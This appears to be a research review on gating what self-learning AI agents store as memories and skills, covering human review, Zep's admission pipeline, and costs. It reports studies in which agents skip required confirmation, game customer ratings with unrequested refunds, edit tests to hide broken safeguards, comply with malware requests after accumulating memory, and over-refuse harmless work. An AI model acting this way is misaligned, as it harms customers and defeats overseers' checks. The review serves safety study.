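In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the contents of agents' memories to see whether the agents' performance changed. They tested four memory systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank, with 13 language models. In some tests, they scrambled a lesson or replaced it with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols. They also shuffled the steps of stored trajectories or swapped in trajectories from unrelated tasks.

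With ExpeL, replacing the successful examples with irrelevant ones greatly reduced performance on most tasks, while replacing the insights with symbols usually made little difference. ReasoningBank supplies only lessons, so its agents had no trajectories to rely on. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four WebArena sites tested, but replacing their text with symbols had little effect and sometimes helped slightly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having an advice section in the context, whatever it contains.

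This could also explain an odd result from Ouyang and colleagues. Their judge labelled only 72.7% of runs correctly, but ReasoningBank performed about equally well with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. They interpret this as robustness to labelling errors, but the agent may instead make little use of the content of many lessons.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that agents neglect lessons because many are vague, because models give more weight to the current run, and because some tasks are easy enough to do from the model's existing knowledge. Lessons can also mislead agents. In half of the WebArena map tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved without lessons but failed with them, the agent reached a conclusion too early. An agent may assume from a lesson that an item exists or an action will work, and skip the check.

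Lessons can still matter despite these results. In Zhu and colleagues' retail tests, wrong lessons made agents more likely to repeat particular errors. Success rates can also hide changes in how an agent works. An agent that skipped confirmation because of a lesson would still count as successful if it paid the correct refund.

The difference between lessons and trajectories is a particular problem for ExpeL. Its agents depend most on the successful trajectories, which it selects by outcome alone. An agent might therefore copy run B even if its context also contains a warning about confirmation.

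## What does human review of new skills catch?

A person who knows the refund procedure could keep run B out of the library, or add the missing confirmation before another agent uses the skill. Few systems include such a review. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists human review as one of four kinds of admission gate, alongside tests in an isolated environment, language-model judges and formal proofs. Li compares the admission checks of more than 30 representative systems and doesn't list human review for any of them.

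### What the reviewer sees

Suppose a system turns run B into this skill:

1. Authenticate the customer.
2. Check that the order is eligible for a refund.
3. Deduct 10% from the item's price and leave out the shipping.
4. Issue the refund.

Every line is correct and the skill looks complete, but it is missing a line. A reviewer will find the omission only by comparing the skill with the shop's procedure. The other faults a reviewer can find depend on how much of the original run the system shows.

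| View | Faults it can reveal | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill text alone | Wrong rules, customers' details, steps that fit only one case | Visible only to someone who knows that confirmation is required | Visible if the 20% fee reached the text |
| Text with supporting events | Also steps that the run doesn't support | No help, because every step in the text really happened | Shows the $90 payment, which is correct |
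| Full trajectory | Also skipped steps and false statements to the customer | Shows a payment with no confirmation before it | Shows the faulty arithmetic if the system logs reasoning |

A reviewer can't tell from the skill text whether the agent skipped confirmation or the model that wrote the skill left that step out. The skill needs the step either way, but the shop can find out only from the trajectory whether an agent has been paying refunds without asking.

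*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser interface that offers more than one of these views. Users can inspect and edit proposed memory updates before the agent saves them. A separate screen shows the whole trajectory, with failed attempts and recoveries highlighted, and lets users attach guidance to a step. Someone reading run B could attach the note "ask the customer first" to the payment, and the system would save it for similar tasks. Zhuang and colleagues demonstrated the interface in three walkthroughs, none of which involved reviewing a skill, and did not run a user study.

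### How Zep Agent Skills admits a skill

In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a working admission gate in unusual detail. They work for Zep AI, which sells the service they describe, Zep Agent Skills. The service stores each attempt as a list of observable events, such as messages and tool calls, without the model's hidden reasoning.

The service records the reported outcome separately from the strength of the evidence for it. An agent's report of its own success counts only as weak evidence. Strong evidence has to come from a tool, an authorised person or an outside system that the customer has registered as a verifier. This prevents an agent from passing off its own opinion as an independent check. However, Chalef and colleagues say that the service authenticates who verified an outcome but does not prove that the outcome is true.

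A new skill then goes through these stages:

1. A language model called the Reflector reads the attempts and proposes a skill, or a change to an existing one. It must cite the events that support each claim. Only strongly verified successes can support a step, while failures can support a warning.
2. Ordinary code checks that each cited event exists. Scanners look for personal data, passwords and instructions that an attacker may have planted in a tool's output.
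3. A second model role, the Curator, marks each claim as supported or unsupported and compares the proposal with existing skills.
4. Scanners check the finished skill, and the service applies the customer's admission policy.

By default, the service admits any skill that passes these checks. Chalef and colleagues chose this so that a new skill can help on the next run. Customers can instead require a person to approve every skill, or only skills that are for certain kinds of task or use certain tools. Only a person can decide to share a skill with another agent's library. Approval has to come from an authenticated person, so an agent can't approve its own skill with a program's access key.

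The reviewer sees the skill with the evidence marked for each cited field, while agents receive a version without the citations. The service also records which attempts the Reflector read and which it left out. The reviewer must accept or reject related changes together and can restore an earlier version if a later one turns out badly.

### Run B under this design

Suppose the shop registers its payment database as a verifier, and the database confirms that the customer received the correct $90. Run B now counts as a strongly verified success. The Reflector can cite a real event for each of the four steps, and the Curator can mark them all as supported. Checking these citations confirms that the listed steps happened but doesn't reveal that a step is missing. Unless one of the models detects the omission, the service will admit the skill automatically.

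The service's ranking could then promote it. Search results depend partly on a weight

w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

where n is the number of separate tasks that support the skill, t is the number of later uses with a strongly verified success or failure, and s is the number of those that succeeded. The constant k sets how much the original evidence counts. With one supporting task, the skill starts at 0.5. If k is 4 and the next ten refunds are all for the right amount, the weight rises to (2 + 10) / 14 ≈ 0.86, even if the agent never asks for confirmation. A later compliant run might lead the Curator to add the missing step, but the database would give it no reason to.

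The shop could prevent this in several ways. It could register a verifier that applies the four refund tests as well as checking the amount. It could also require each new refund skill to pass an evaluation, which the shop would run itself because the service doesn't execute skills. Or it could require human approval for any skill that uses the payment tool, but the reviewer would have to notice the omission.

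The published results don't show how often a reviewer would catch a problem in a new skill. Chalef and colleagues admitted skills automatically in all their main tests. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each task, the service wrote skills from the successful attempts, and three cheaper models attempted the same tasks with and without those skills. The skills raised success rates in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 points. On a set of banking tasks, the gain was 17.0 points for tasks where Opus had succeeded in all four attempts and 0.6 points for tasks where it had never succeeded. Success meant passing the benchmarks' own checkers, so the gains don't show whether the skills followed the required procedures.

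A human reviewer might have caught one of the failures. Two versions of an AppWorld task used different rules, one for songs that a user had "liked and downloaded" and the other for songs "liked or downloaded". The service kept only one rule, and two of the nine model settings did worse with the skills than without them. A reviewer who saw both source attempts could have asked for a separate skill for each rule.

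### What SkillsBench measures

People sometimes cite *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence for human review. It tested agents on 87 tasks with and without skills that human contributors supplied. Across 18 combinations of agent program and model, these skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three combinations, it also tested skills that the agent wrote for itself.

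| Agent program and model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

This compares skills from different authors. A test of review would compare the results of the same agent-written skills before and after people checked them. Maintainers did review the human-curated skills, spending at least 30 minutes on each submission that passed the automatic checks, and accepted 87 of 400 submissions. But they judged the whole task, including its data and tests, and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The benchmark therefore favours tasks where the contributors' skills help.

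Unlike the skills in most agent memories, the self-generated skills didn't come from a successful run. The agent had to write them before solving the task, with instructions not to solve it. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skill it had been given, so some of the poor results had nothing to do with what the skills contained.

Two of the self-generated skills show what a careful reader might find in the text alone. One stated as a "critical gotcha" that a 3D scan used millimetres, and it applied a unit conversion. The agent trusted it and calculated a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-curated skill warned against that assumption, although the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too. The other skill raised the score, but it named the faulty parts of one app and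 the items the test would check. A reviewer could have seen that it was an answer key with little use elsewhere.

Human-curated skills have faults too. Agents did worse with them on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points, often because a skill prescribed a heavier method than the task needed. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) reused some of these skills and had to refine or remove several, including instructions for things agents could already do. In *Skill∞* (2026), skills that a program had repeatedly improved reached 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for the human-curated ones. Good skills don't have to come from people, which is another reason not to treat the SkillsBench gap as a measure of the value of human judgement.

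### How closely do people look?

No study found so far measures how many faulty skills human reviewers catch, how long they spend on each review, or how often they approve a skill without reading it. Xiong and colleagues only simulated their human reviewer, so the nearest evidence comes from code review and permission prompts that agents show before they act. Both differ from skill review because a person approving an action is usually holding up a task, while the review of a new skill can be delayed.

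Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached, and each person spent about 142 seconds on the decisions, or roughly eight seconds per action.

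| Action nobody had requested | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Some of these approvals may have been deliberate rather than missed errors, since a user might be glad to have the insurance. But each prompt described the action in plain language, including the unwanted part, whereas a reviewer of the skill from run B would have to notice that something was missing.

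Reading a skill also takes longer than eight seconds. In the public collections that Li and colleagues sampled, the median skill's main file was about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it once would take almost four minutes, without checking any evidence. On the busiest day in their data, people and programs added 33,692 skills to public collections, or more than 2,000 hours of reading at that rate. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, concludes that human evaluation "does not scale". A single shop would add far fewer skills, so this argument is stronger for public collections than for private libraries.

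Professional developers also approve agents' actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Awareness of the risks evidently isn't enough to make people check, since developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%).

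The survey relies on developers' self-reports, but it suggests two reasons why skill review might go badly. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and skills written by a language model usually look plausible. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so many of the others may have no trajectory to compare with a skill. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed between two versions, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. The survey can't show that the diffs made them careful, but showing reviewers what a new version adds and removes would be easy to try.

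An approval request can also give people too little information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. Reviewers can miss a skill's effects in the same way if its readable instructions call a script that they don't open.

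### What current products ask users to approve

Coding agents' approval settings mainly cover actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve an action once or grant a broader permission for the session or longer. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which passes many of these decisions to a model, was partly a response to approval fatigue. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or tiredness, so products shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in products show a single raw command, which gives users less information than a diff or a plan would.

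None of this counts as reviewing a memory. Zhuang and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that users typically could not see what agents were storing or discarding. Skills, by contrast, are ordinary files that a user can open. But an agent with permission to edit files for a whole session could therefore save a skill without asking again.

For companies that build their own agents, Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* recommends blocking clearly harmful memory writes and sending ambiguous ones to a queue for a person to check. Each queued item should include the agent, session, time and source so that the reviewer can trace where it came from. The guidance is mainly about attacks and prohibited content. A record of run B contains neither, so it would probably never reach the queue.

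### Should people review only the most important skills?

It makes sense for reviewers with limited time to focus on skills that many agents share or that can move money, delete data or contact customers. A flawed refund skill shared by 200 agents can do far more damage than a flawed report-formatting skill used by one. Zep's optional rules follow this logic, and run B would reach a reviewer if the shop put its payment tool on the list. With fewer skills to review, the reviewer would also have time to read the trajectory and the shop's procedure, which is unrealistic for every small change.

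However, asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful, so a team that sends only its riskiest skills to a reviewer still has to make sure the reviewer reads them. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The 44 people in this group saw just over half as many prompts as the first group, who decided on every action, but they blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the first group's 59.6%. People in a third group set their own rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

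The main objection to selective review is that small shortcuts never reach a reviewer. For example, one skill might stop reading the order number back to the customer, another might skip a second look at the account, and a third might stop recording why the customer returned the item. None of these changes would justify a review alone, but together they could leave the shop unable to settle a dispute. Even a reviewer who saw every change might approve each one because it differed so little from the last version, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals. Zep keeps old versions, so a reviewer could compare the current skill with the first approved one, which would make the accumulated changes easier to see.

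A shop could also review a random sample of its low-risk skills. If it checks a fraction r of them and a reviewer spots a given shortcut with probability p, the chance of catching a shortcut that appears in m skills at least once is

1 − (1 − rp)^m

Suppose the shop checks 5% of new skills and reviewers spot the shortcut 60% of the time. The chance of finding the shortcut is 3% if it appears in one skill, about 46% if it appears in 20, and about 95% if it appears in 100. Sampling therefore works best against shortcuts that spread. But if reviewers have come to regard a shortcut as normal, their chance of spotting it is close to zero, and a larger sample won't help.

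## What can no check on a single trajectory catch?

Even if an admission gate let in only runs that followed the rules and reasoned soundly, an agent using the stored runs could still behave worse than one with no memory. Habits that help with ordinary tasks can carry over to requests the agent should refuse, and an agent can learn a bad habit from many records that are each acceptable on their own.

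### Memories of harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, built memories from harmless tasks only, then tested whether agents did more harm with them. They first used Agent Workflow Memory, with workflows drawn from WebArena tasks, and tested it on BrowserART's 100 harmful browser tasks and 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench. For household robots, they built the memory from 269 safe tasks in SafeAgentBench and tested it on 269 hazardous ones. The table gives the share of tests with an unsafe result, before and after the agent received the memory.

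| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 57% → 64% | 21% → 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 35% → 38% | 30% → 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 40% → 43% | 25% → 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 46% → 51% | 25% → 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 52% → 54% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56% → 58% | 20% → 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 57% → 58% | 16% → 21% |

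Claude's increase on BrowserART is only six requests, which could be chance on its own, but chance is a poor explanation for all 21 rates rising. Unsafe results also increased with ReasoningBank, which adds lessons as the agent works. They rose early and never returned to their starting level, although in the longest test, of more than 800 steps, they rose only from about 52% to just over 55%.

In one household example, the agent's memory advised it to identify and activate key components, locate objects before handling them, and break a task into steps. When the user asked it to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent cited all three lessons and planned to carry out the request. Each lesson is sensible advice for ordinary chores, so an auditor would have little reason to reject any of them.

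Annotators reviewed cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the agent had applied a general procedure, or a step that was harmless in its original setting. In others, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. These format fixes accounted for 9% of Claude's cases on BrowserART and 39% in the household tests, so some of the increase in unsafe responses came from greater competence rather than greater willingness.

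### Is it the memories or the longer context?

Long inputs can make models less reliable, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether length explained the increase in unsafe behavior with memory. They removed the memories and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same average amount. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 37% without memory, 51% with ReasoningBank's memories and 38% with the longer instructions. Claude's rates were 17%, 22% and 17%. Three other models showed the same pattern, so length explains very little of the increase.

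The control doesn't rule out other explanations. In the published examples, the memories came with an instruction to discuss each one "and then take action", but the replacement text has no such instruction. The instruction itself might push an agent to act, whatever the memories contain. A better control would keep the instruction and fill the memory section with irrelevant text, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues did in their tests of whether agents use lessons.

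However, the instruction can't easily explain why agents that retrieved more memories were less safe on both web and household tests. In the household test, agents that retrieved seven or nine memories did consistently worse than those that retrieved one or three. An admission gate can't control how many memories are retrieved, because the system decides that only when a new task arrives.

### Stored refusals help, but at a cost

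Deployed agents will also receive harmful requests, and their responses may end up in memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to ReasoningBank in three versions: completed tasks only, refusals only, or both.

Storing completed harmful tasks made GPT-4o steadily less safe on the web tests. Storing refusals, with or without completed tasks, prevented most of this decline, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused too many of them. Three other models showed a similar trade-off in the household tests, where memory containing both refusals and completed tasks fell between memory containing only one of them on both safety and usefulness.

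An outcome-only gate that counts every refusal as a failure would discard justified refusals, which are helpful examples. But a gate that admitted all of them could make the agent too cautious. Each refusal may be correct on its own, so the gate would also have to check how many the store already holds.

### A coding agent that refused less

*Your Agent May Misevolve* uses the term "misevolution" for harm that results from an agent's learning from experience. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. It then received 160 requests for malicious software.

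The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before it had the memory and 54.4% afterward, while the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the memory, it neither refused nor fully complied. The share of ordinary problems it solved also rose, from 46% to 60%, so the memory would have passed a gate that tested only usefulness.

The prompt with the memory also included a suggestion to use past strategies to complete the current task. No control separated the effect of that wording from the effect of the strategies, so the 45-point drop may overstate the harm done by the strategies themselves.

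### Copying whatever earned good ratings

The same researchers wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent past interactions, customers' ratings and the success rate of each possible action. In one, a customer asked, "What is your exchange policy?" Gemini 2.5 Pro issued a full refund, because refunds had a 99.5% success rate and explaining the policy had 2%.

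In one run of the 40 cases with memory, unsafe responses ranged from 14 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without memory. The instructions defined success as a rating of at least 90 out of 100, which encouraged agents to seek high ratings, but that wasn't enough to cause harm until the agents learned how from the memory.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test on eleven newer models. They also tried a prompt-based safety reminder. These are the average unsafe rates across all eleven:

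| Field | No memory | With memory | Memory and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without memory. Yet it was one of the models that did more harm on BrowserART after receiving memories of harmless tasks, so passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the other. The replication isn't fully independent, because both studies came from Shanghai AI Laboratory and share several authors.

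Warning agents helped only partly. In the original study, telling agents to treat memories as references instead of rules lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. It also raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, without reducing the number of ordinary problems it solved. In the replication, the reminder eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but left its unsafe rate in customer service at 100%. For two other models, the unsafe rate in sales rose from 80% to 100%.

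### The collapse at round 60

The 40 cases show what agents do with a one-sided memory, but the researchers wrote those memories by hand. They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, testing it with ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings.

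A step-level check might have kept that refund out of memory, so the collapse partly supports checking individual runs. It also happened in a single simulation, which the researchers didn't repeat without the bad record to see whether the agent would have formed the habit anyway.

### How acceptable refunds add up to a bad habit

The exchange-policy case is harder for a step-level check. A shop's policy could reasonably allow two of the stored refunds, one for a late package and one for an item in the wrong colour. The third went to a customer who had only asked about returns, and a rule against unrequested refunds would reject it. But removing that record would barely change the contrast between 99.5% and 2%, which comes from the whole history of ratings.

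A store can become one-sided even if the agent never makes a mistake. Suppose 20% of a shop's customers are entitled to a refund, and the agent always decides correctly. Customers give high ratings to 95% of refunds and 30% of other replies, and the system saves only highly rated conversations. The share of saved conversations with a refund is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 44%

Refunds are now more than twice as common in memory as they should be in practice. A perfect policy check would reject none of the saved conversations, because the agent followed the policy in all of them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that local success shows that an update is useful, but not that the agent has permission to use it more broadly.

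*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo et al., 2026) tested agents on memories that seem reasonable separately but mislead in combination. For example, repeated reports that coffee relieved a headache could lead an agent to recommend too much of it. The agent answered three related questions in turn, and the system stored each answer before the next question. With GPT-4o, the share of harmful answers rose from 88.9% to 91.7% over the three rounds, and from 87.0% to 94.0% when a simulated user rewarded risky advice.

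These memories were deliberately contaminated, and most of the harm was present in the first round. Many misleading entries also left out an important warning. GPT-5.2 checked each one against a corrected version when the team built the benchmark, so an auditor with good reference material might have caught some of them individually.

### Sound runs that produce overbroad lessons

A correct run can also produce a lesson that is wrong elsewhere, as Hippo's early "N/A" lesson was. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tests this on software maintenance tasks. In each practice task, the code is correct and the agent can't edit it, but a test is out of date, so updating the test is the right solution. After ten such tasks, the agent's notes often contain a rule to update the test whenever it conflicts with the code.

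The agent then faces 50 cases in which the test is correct and the code is a broken safeguard, such as an access check, so following the rule hides the fault. The study concludes that memory can cause cheating in this way, though an auditor who read the ten practice runs would have found nothing wrong with any of them.

*Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) describes a gate that restricts each lesson to its own family of tasks unless there is explicit support for using it elsewhere. This would stop a refund lesson from affecting flight bookings. It might not help in *The Memory Trap*, where the harmless and harmful cases look like the same kind of task. The lesson there needs a condition that the agent find out whether the code or the test is wrong before changing either.

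### Rules that change after admission

Refund run A followed the shop's procedure and correctly paid $90. If the shop later raises its restocking fee from 10% to 15%, the correct refund becomes $85, and the stored run becomes a bad example that no check at admission could have caught.

Current systems often miss such changes. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) tested whether memory systems retire an old entry when a conversation shows that the facts have changed. The update step in Mem0, a memory system for agents, detected 33.3% of established changes. It also wrongly retired an entry in 8.2% of cases where someone had only suggested a change. A system that updated more readily might catch more real changes, but it could also discard the entry for the current fee because a customer had asked for a different one.

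Another approach is to check a memory just before using it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) secretly changes the environment after an agent has formed its memories, then records the action the agent proposes. To find which facts matter, the researchers change one at a time and check whether the action's outcome changes. For the refund, the facts that matter would include the current fee and whether the order is still eligible. An agent could look these up again without rechecking everything it remembers.

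### Habits that spread through a shared library

A shared library can spread ordinary habits as well as the cheating that Hu and colleagues studied, and a habit that suits one agent may not suit another. For instance, an agent that serves only business customers might correctly learn to skip a question they always answer the same way, but an agent that serves the public would still need to ask it.

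Shared experience can also make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let agents join an online forum for AI agents and edit their own instruction files. When they gave one agent's edited file to four models, the success rate of attacks using hidden instructions fell by 3 to 20 points for every model. The forum had an unusual amount of discussion about security, which may explain the improvement. The effect of shared memory on safety therefore depends on what the agents have been learning from.

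### Testing the agent with the memory loaded

A gate can check for these problems by testing the agent's behaviour with the new memory in its context. *Your Agent May Misevolve* includes this in a deployment checklist, which recommends running a set of safety tests on every changed component before it goes live.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a gate that replays past sessions with a proposed rule loaded. It rejects the rule if any previously good result gets worse, however much the rule improves its target. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which surveys robots that learn from experience, also recommends checking tasks individually, because a higher average can hide tasks the agent no longer completes.

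An agent's performance varies from run to run, even with the same memory. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured this on tasks that an agent had solved on every attempt. After accepted memory updates, the agent no longer reliably solved 9.5% of these tasks. When the agent was rerun with unchanged memory, the figure was 25.9%. With that much variation, a gate that allowed no failures on 42 such tasks would almost always reject an unchanged memory.

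The gate in that study also gave false alarms. In one run, the researchers admitted updates whether or not they passed the gate, including two that seemed to lower the score by 10.4 and 6.2 points. On separate tasks, every resulting memory scored at least 14.5 points above the original. These tests measured ability, so they don't show how well a similar gate would detect a loss of safety.

A developer would need about 700 harmful requests per version, with a separate test set for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as small as Claude's on BrowserART, from 17% to 23%. That rise came from a whole store of workflows, and a single new entry would probably have a much smaller effect. It makes more sense to test the full store at intervals and compare the agent with a version that has no memory. The tests should also include harmless requests, to detect over-refusal.

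### Checking the store as a whole

Some patterns are visible without running the agent. In the earlier example, the shop could count refunds and see that they made up 44% of stored records but only 20% of correct decisions. It could then save more of the correct replies that customers disliked, or stop using ratings to select records.

The shop also needs a way to undo any harmful pattern it finds. *Your Agent May Misevolve* recommends logging every change and keeping earlier versions that have passed safety tests. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* acknowledges that its gates don't provide full rollback or regression testing.

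No study found so far has used safety tests of a whole store as an admission gate and measured whether the agent stayed safe as it kept learning. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing the later memories that a bad entry has influenced, or on how agents behave once they resume learning. Until more evidence is available, a team that restores an earlier store should repeat its tests after the agent has added new memories, because the same ratings could produce the same habit again.

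## What do these checks cost, and when are they worth it?

A shop that applied all four gates to every refund would pay for extra model calls, wait longer for new memories and lose some useful ones. Researchers have measured only some of these costs, and in different systems, so the figures below are rough estimates of the costs and can't be used to rank the gates.

### The cost of each gate

| Cost | Step-level checks | Trajectory audit | Contrastive insights | Human review |
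|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Coded rules: no model calls. AgentPex: about 9 calls, 78,000 tokens and $0.019 per run | $0.002 per run for a small judge; unmeasured for a strong one | Hippo: $0.24 more per task, including its audit, on top of eight attempts | None for the review itself |
| Delay | AgentPex: 139 seconds per run | Unmeasured | Waits for every attempt at the task; time unmeasured | Time in the queue unmeasured |
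| Human time | Writing and testing rules: unmeasured | Checking the judge's verdicts: unmeasured | None per entry | About 4 minutes to read a typical skill (estimate); more with the trajectory |
| Information required | Written policy and a log of actions and messages | Whole trajectory, with the policy and logged reasoning for some faults | Several attempts at one task, with outcomes | Skill, trajectory and procedure |
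| Useful entries lost | 2 of 55 correct runs for one coded rule | 11 of 55 for a strong judge without the policy, 40 of 55 with it | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

Sharma and colleagues measured AgentPex with GPT-5 mini, a cheap model, as the judge. Extracting the rules from an agent's instructions took another five calls and about 35,000 tokens, but a team does this only once per set of instructions. The 139-second wait would be awkward in a live conversation, but it matters less for memory, because the customer has already left and no agent needs the new entry until a similar task arrives.

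The figures for correct runs come from Im, who had people label 120 of the simulated airline and retail conversations. The coded rule checks whether the agent changed the database if and only if the task called for a change. It caught all 11 conversations with a forbidden change. GPT-5.6 Sol caught five of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it, but with the policy it also rejected most of the correct runs. With the policy, the small judge, GPT-4.1 mini, cost a quarter of a cent per conversation but wrongly accepted all 11 of those conversations.

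The coded rule takes few resources to run because it checks so little. Someone has to specify in advance which requests should change the database, and the rule accepts any change when one is due. It would accept refund run B despite the missing confirmation. In 25 of the labelled conversations, a change was due but had the wrong content or came at the wrong time, and the rule failed to catch it.

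Shortening a check's input can also make the check less accurate. In a separate experiment, Im had GPT-4.1 mini approve or reject each database change before the agent made it. To keep the prompt short, the system passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail conversation, the order's status began at character 950, so the model rejected a legitimate change five times and the system ended the conversation. A memory gate that shortens trajectories to save tokens could reject good runs for the same reason.

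### What Hippo's 12.4% includes

Song and colleagues report that on WebArena, Hippo cost $2.17 per task, 12.4% more than the $1.93 for an agent without memory. Hippo compares eight attempts at each task before writing a lesson, but the agent without memory also made eight attempts, at about $0.24 each. A team that now attempts each task once would therefore pay about nine times as much to run Hippo as tested.

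The extra $0.24 per task covers the judge, the reflections and lessons, and the text that memory adds to the agent's prompts. Song and colleagues don't report the judge's share separately. The increase varied by site, from 2% for shop administration to 34% for shopping.

Making eight attempts can help even without memory. On four of the sites, the agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. Hippo succeeded in an average of 71.8% of attempts on those sites. A service that could recognise a correct result might therefore do as well by retrying without memory, and Song and colleagues argue that any system that learns from experience should have to beat retries. But some actions, such as issuing a refund, can't be repeated eight times to choose the best result.

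### Does memory repay its tokens at all?

Checking memories is pointless if the agent would do better without any. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* compared three memory systems with a plain agent that could use its tokens on the task instead. The systems were Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank, and Agent Skill Induction, which turns sequences of clicks and keystrokes into Python functions the agent can call later.

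The researchers ran each system three times on 655 tasks from four WebArena sites. The memory systems could take at most 10 steps per task, and the plain agent could take 15. The plain agent also read web pages with duplicated text removed, which saved tokens. The table gives the average success rate and the tokens used per task, including those used to build and retrieve memories.

| System | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
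|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 44.8%, 73,600 | 32.7%, 90,200 | 42.1%, 95,500 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3%, 99,300 | 27.0%, 88,500 | 38.0%, 115,000 |
| Agent Skill Induction | 41.0%, 107,300 | 29.0%, 99,800 | 40.2%, 125,800 |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3%, 82,600 | 24.6%, 81,000 | 37.0%, 101,900 |

The plain agent had the highest success rate with every model, and with Gemini and Qwen it also used the fewest tokens. Its extra steps explain only part of this advantage. With Gemini, a plain agent limited to ten steps and given the original pages still succeeded on about 41% of tasks, matching the best memory system, and used about 73,000 tokens. In that comparison, memory increased token use without improving the overall success rate.

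Most of the extra tokens Agent Workflow Memory used went to reading memories rather than writing them. On the shopping site with Gemini, building and managing workflows took about 6,300 tokens per task. The agent's own calls used about 16,500 more tokens than the plain ten-step agent's, because retrieved workflows made its prompts longer. A gate that keeps out useless entries could therefore save tokens on later tasks, although no one has measured how many.

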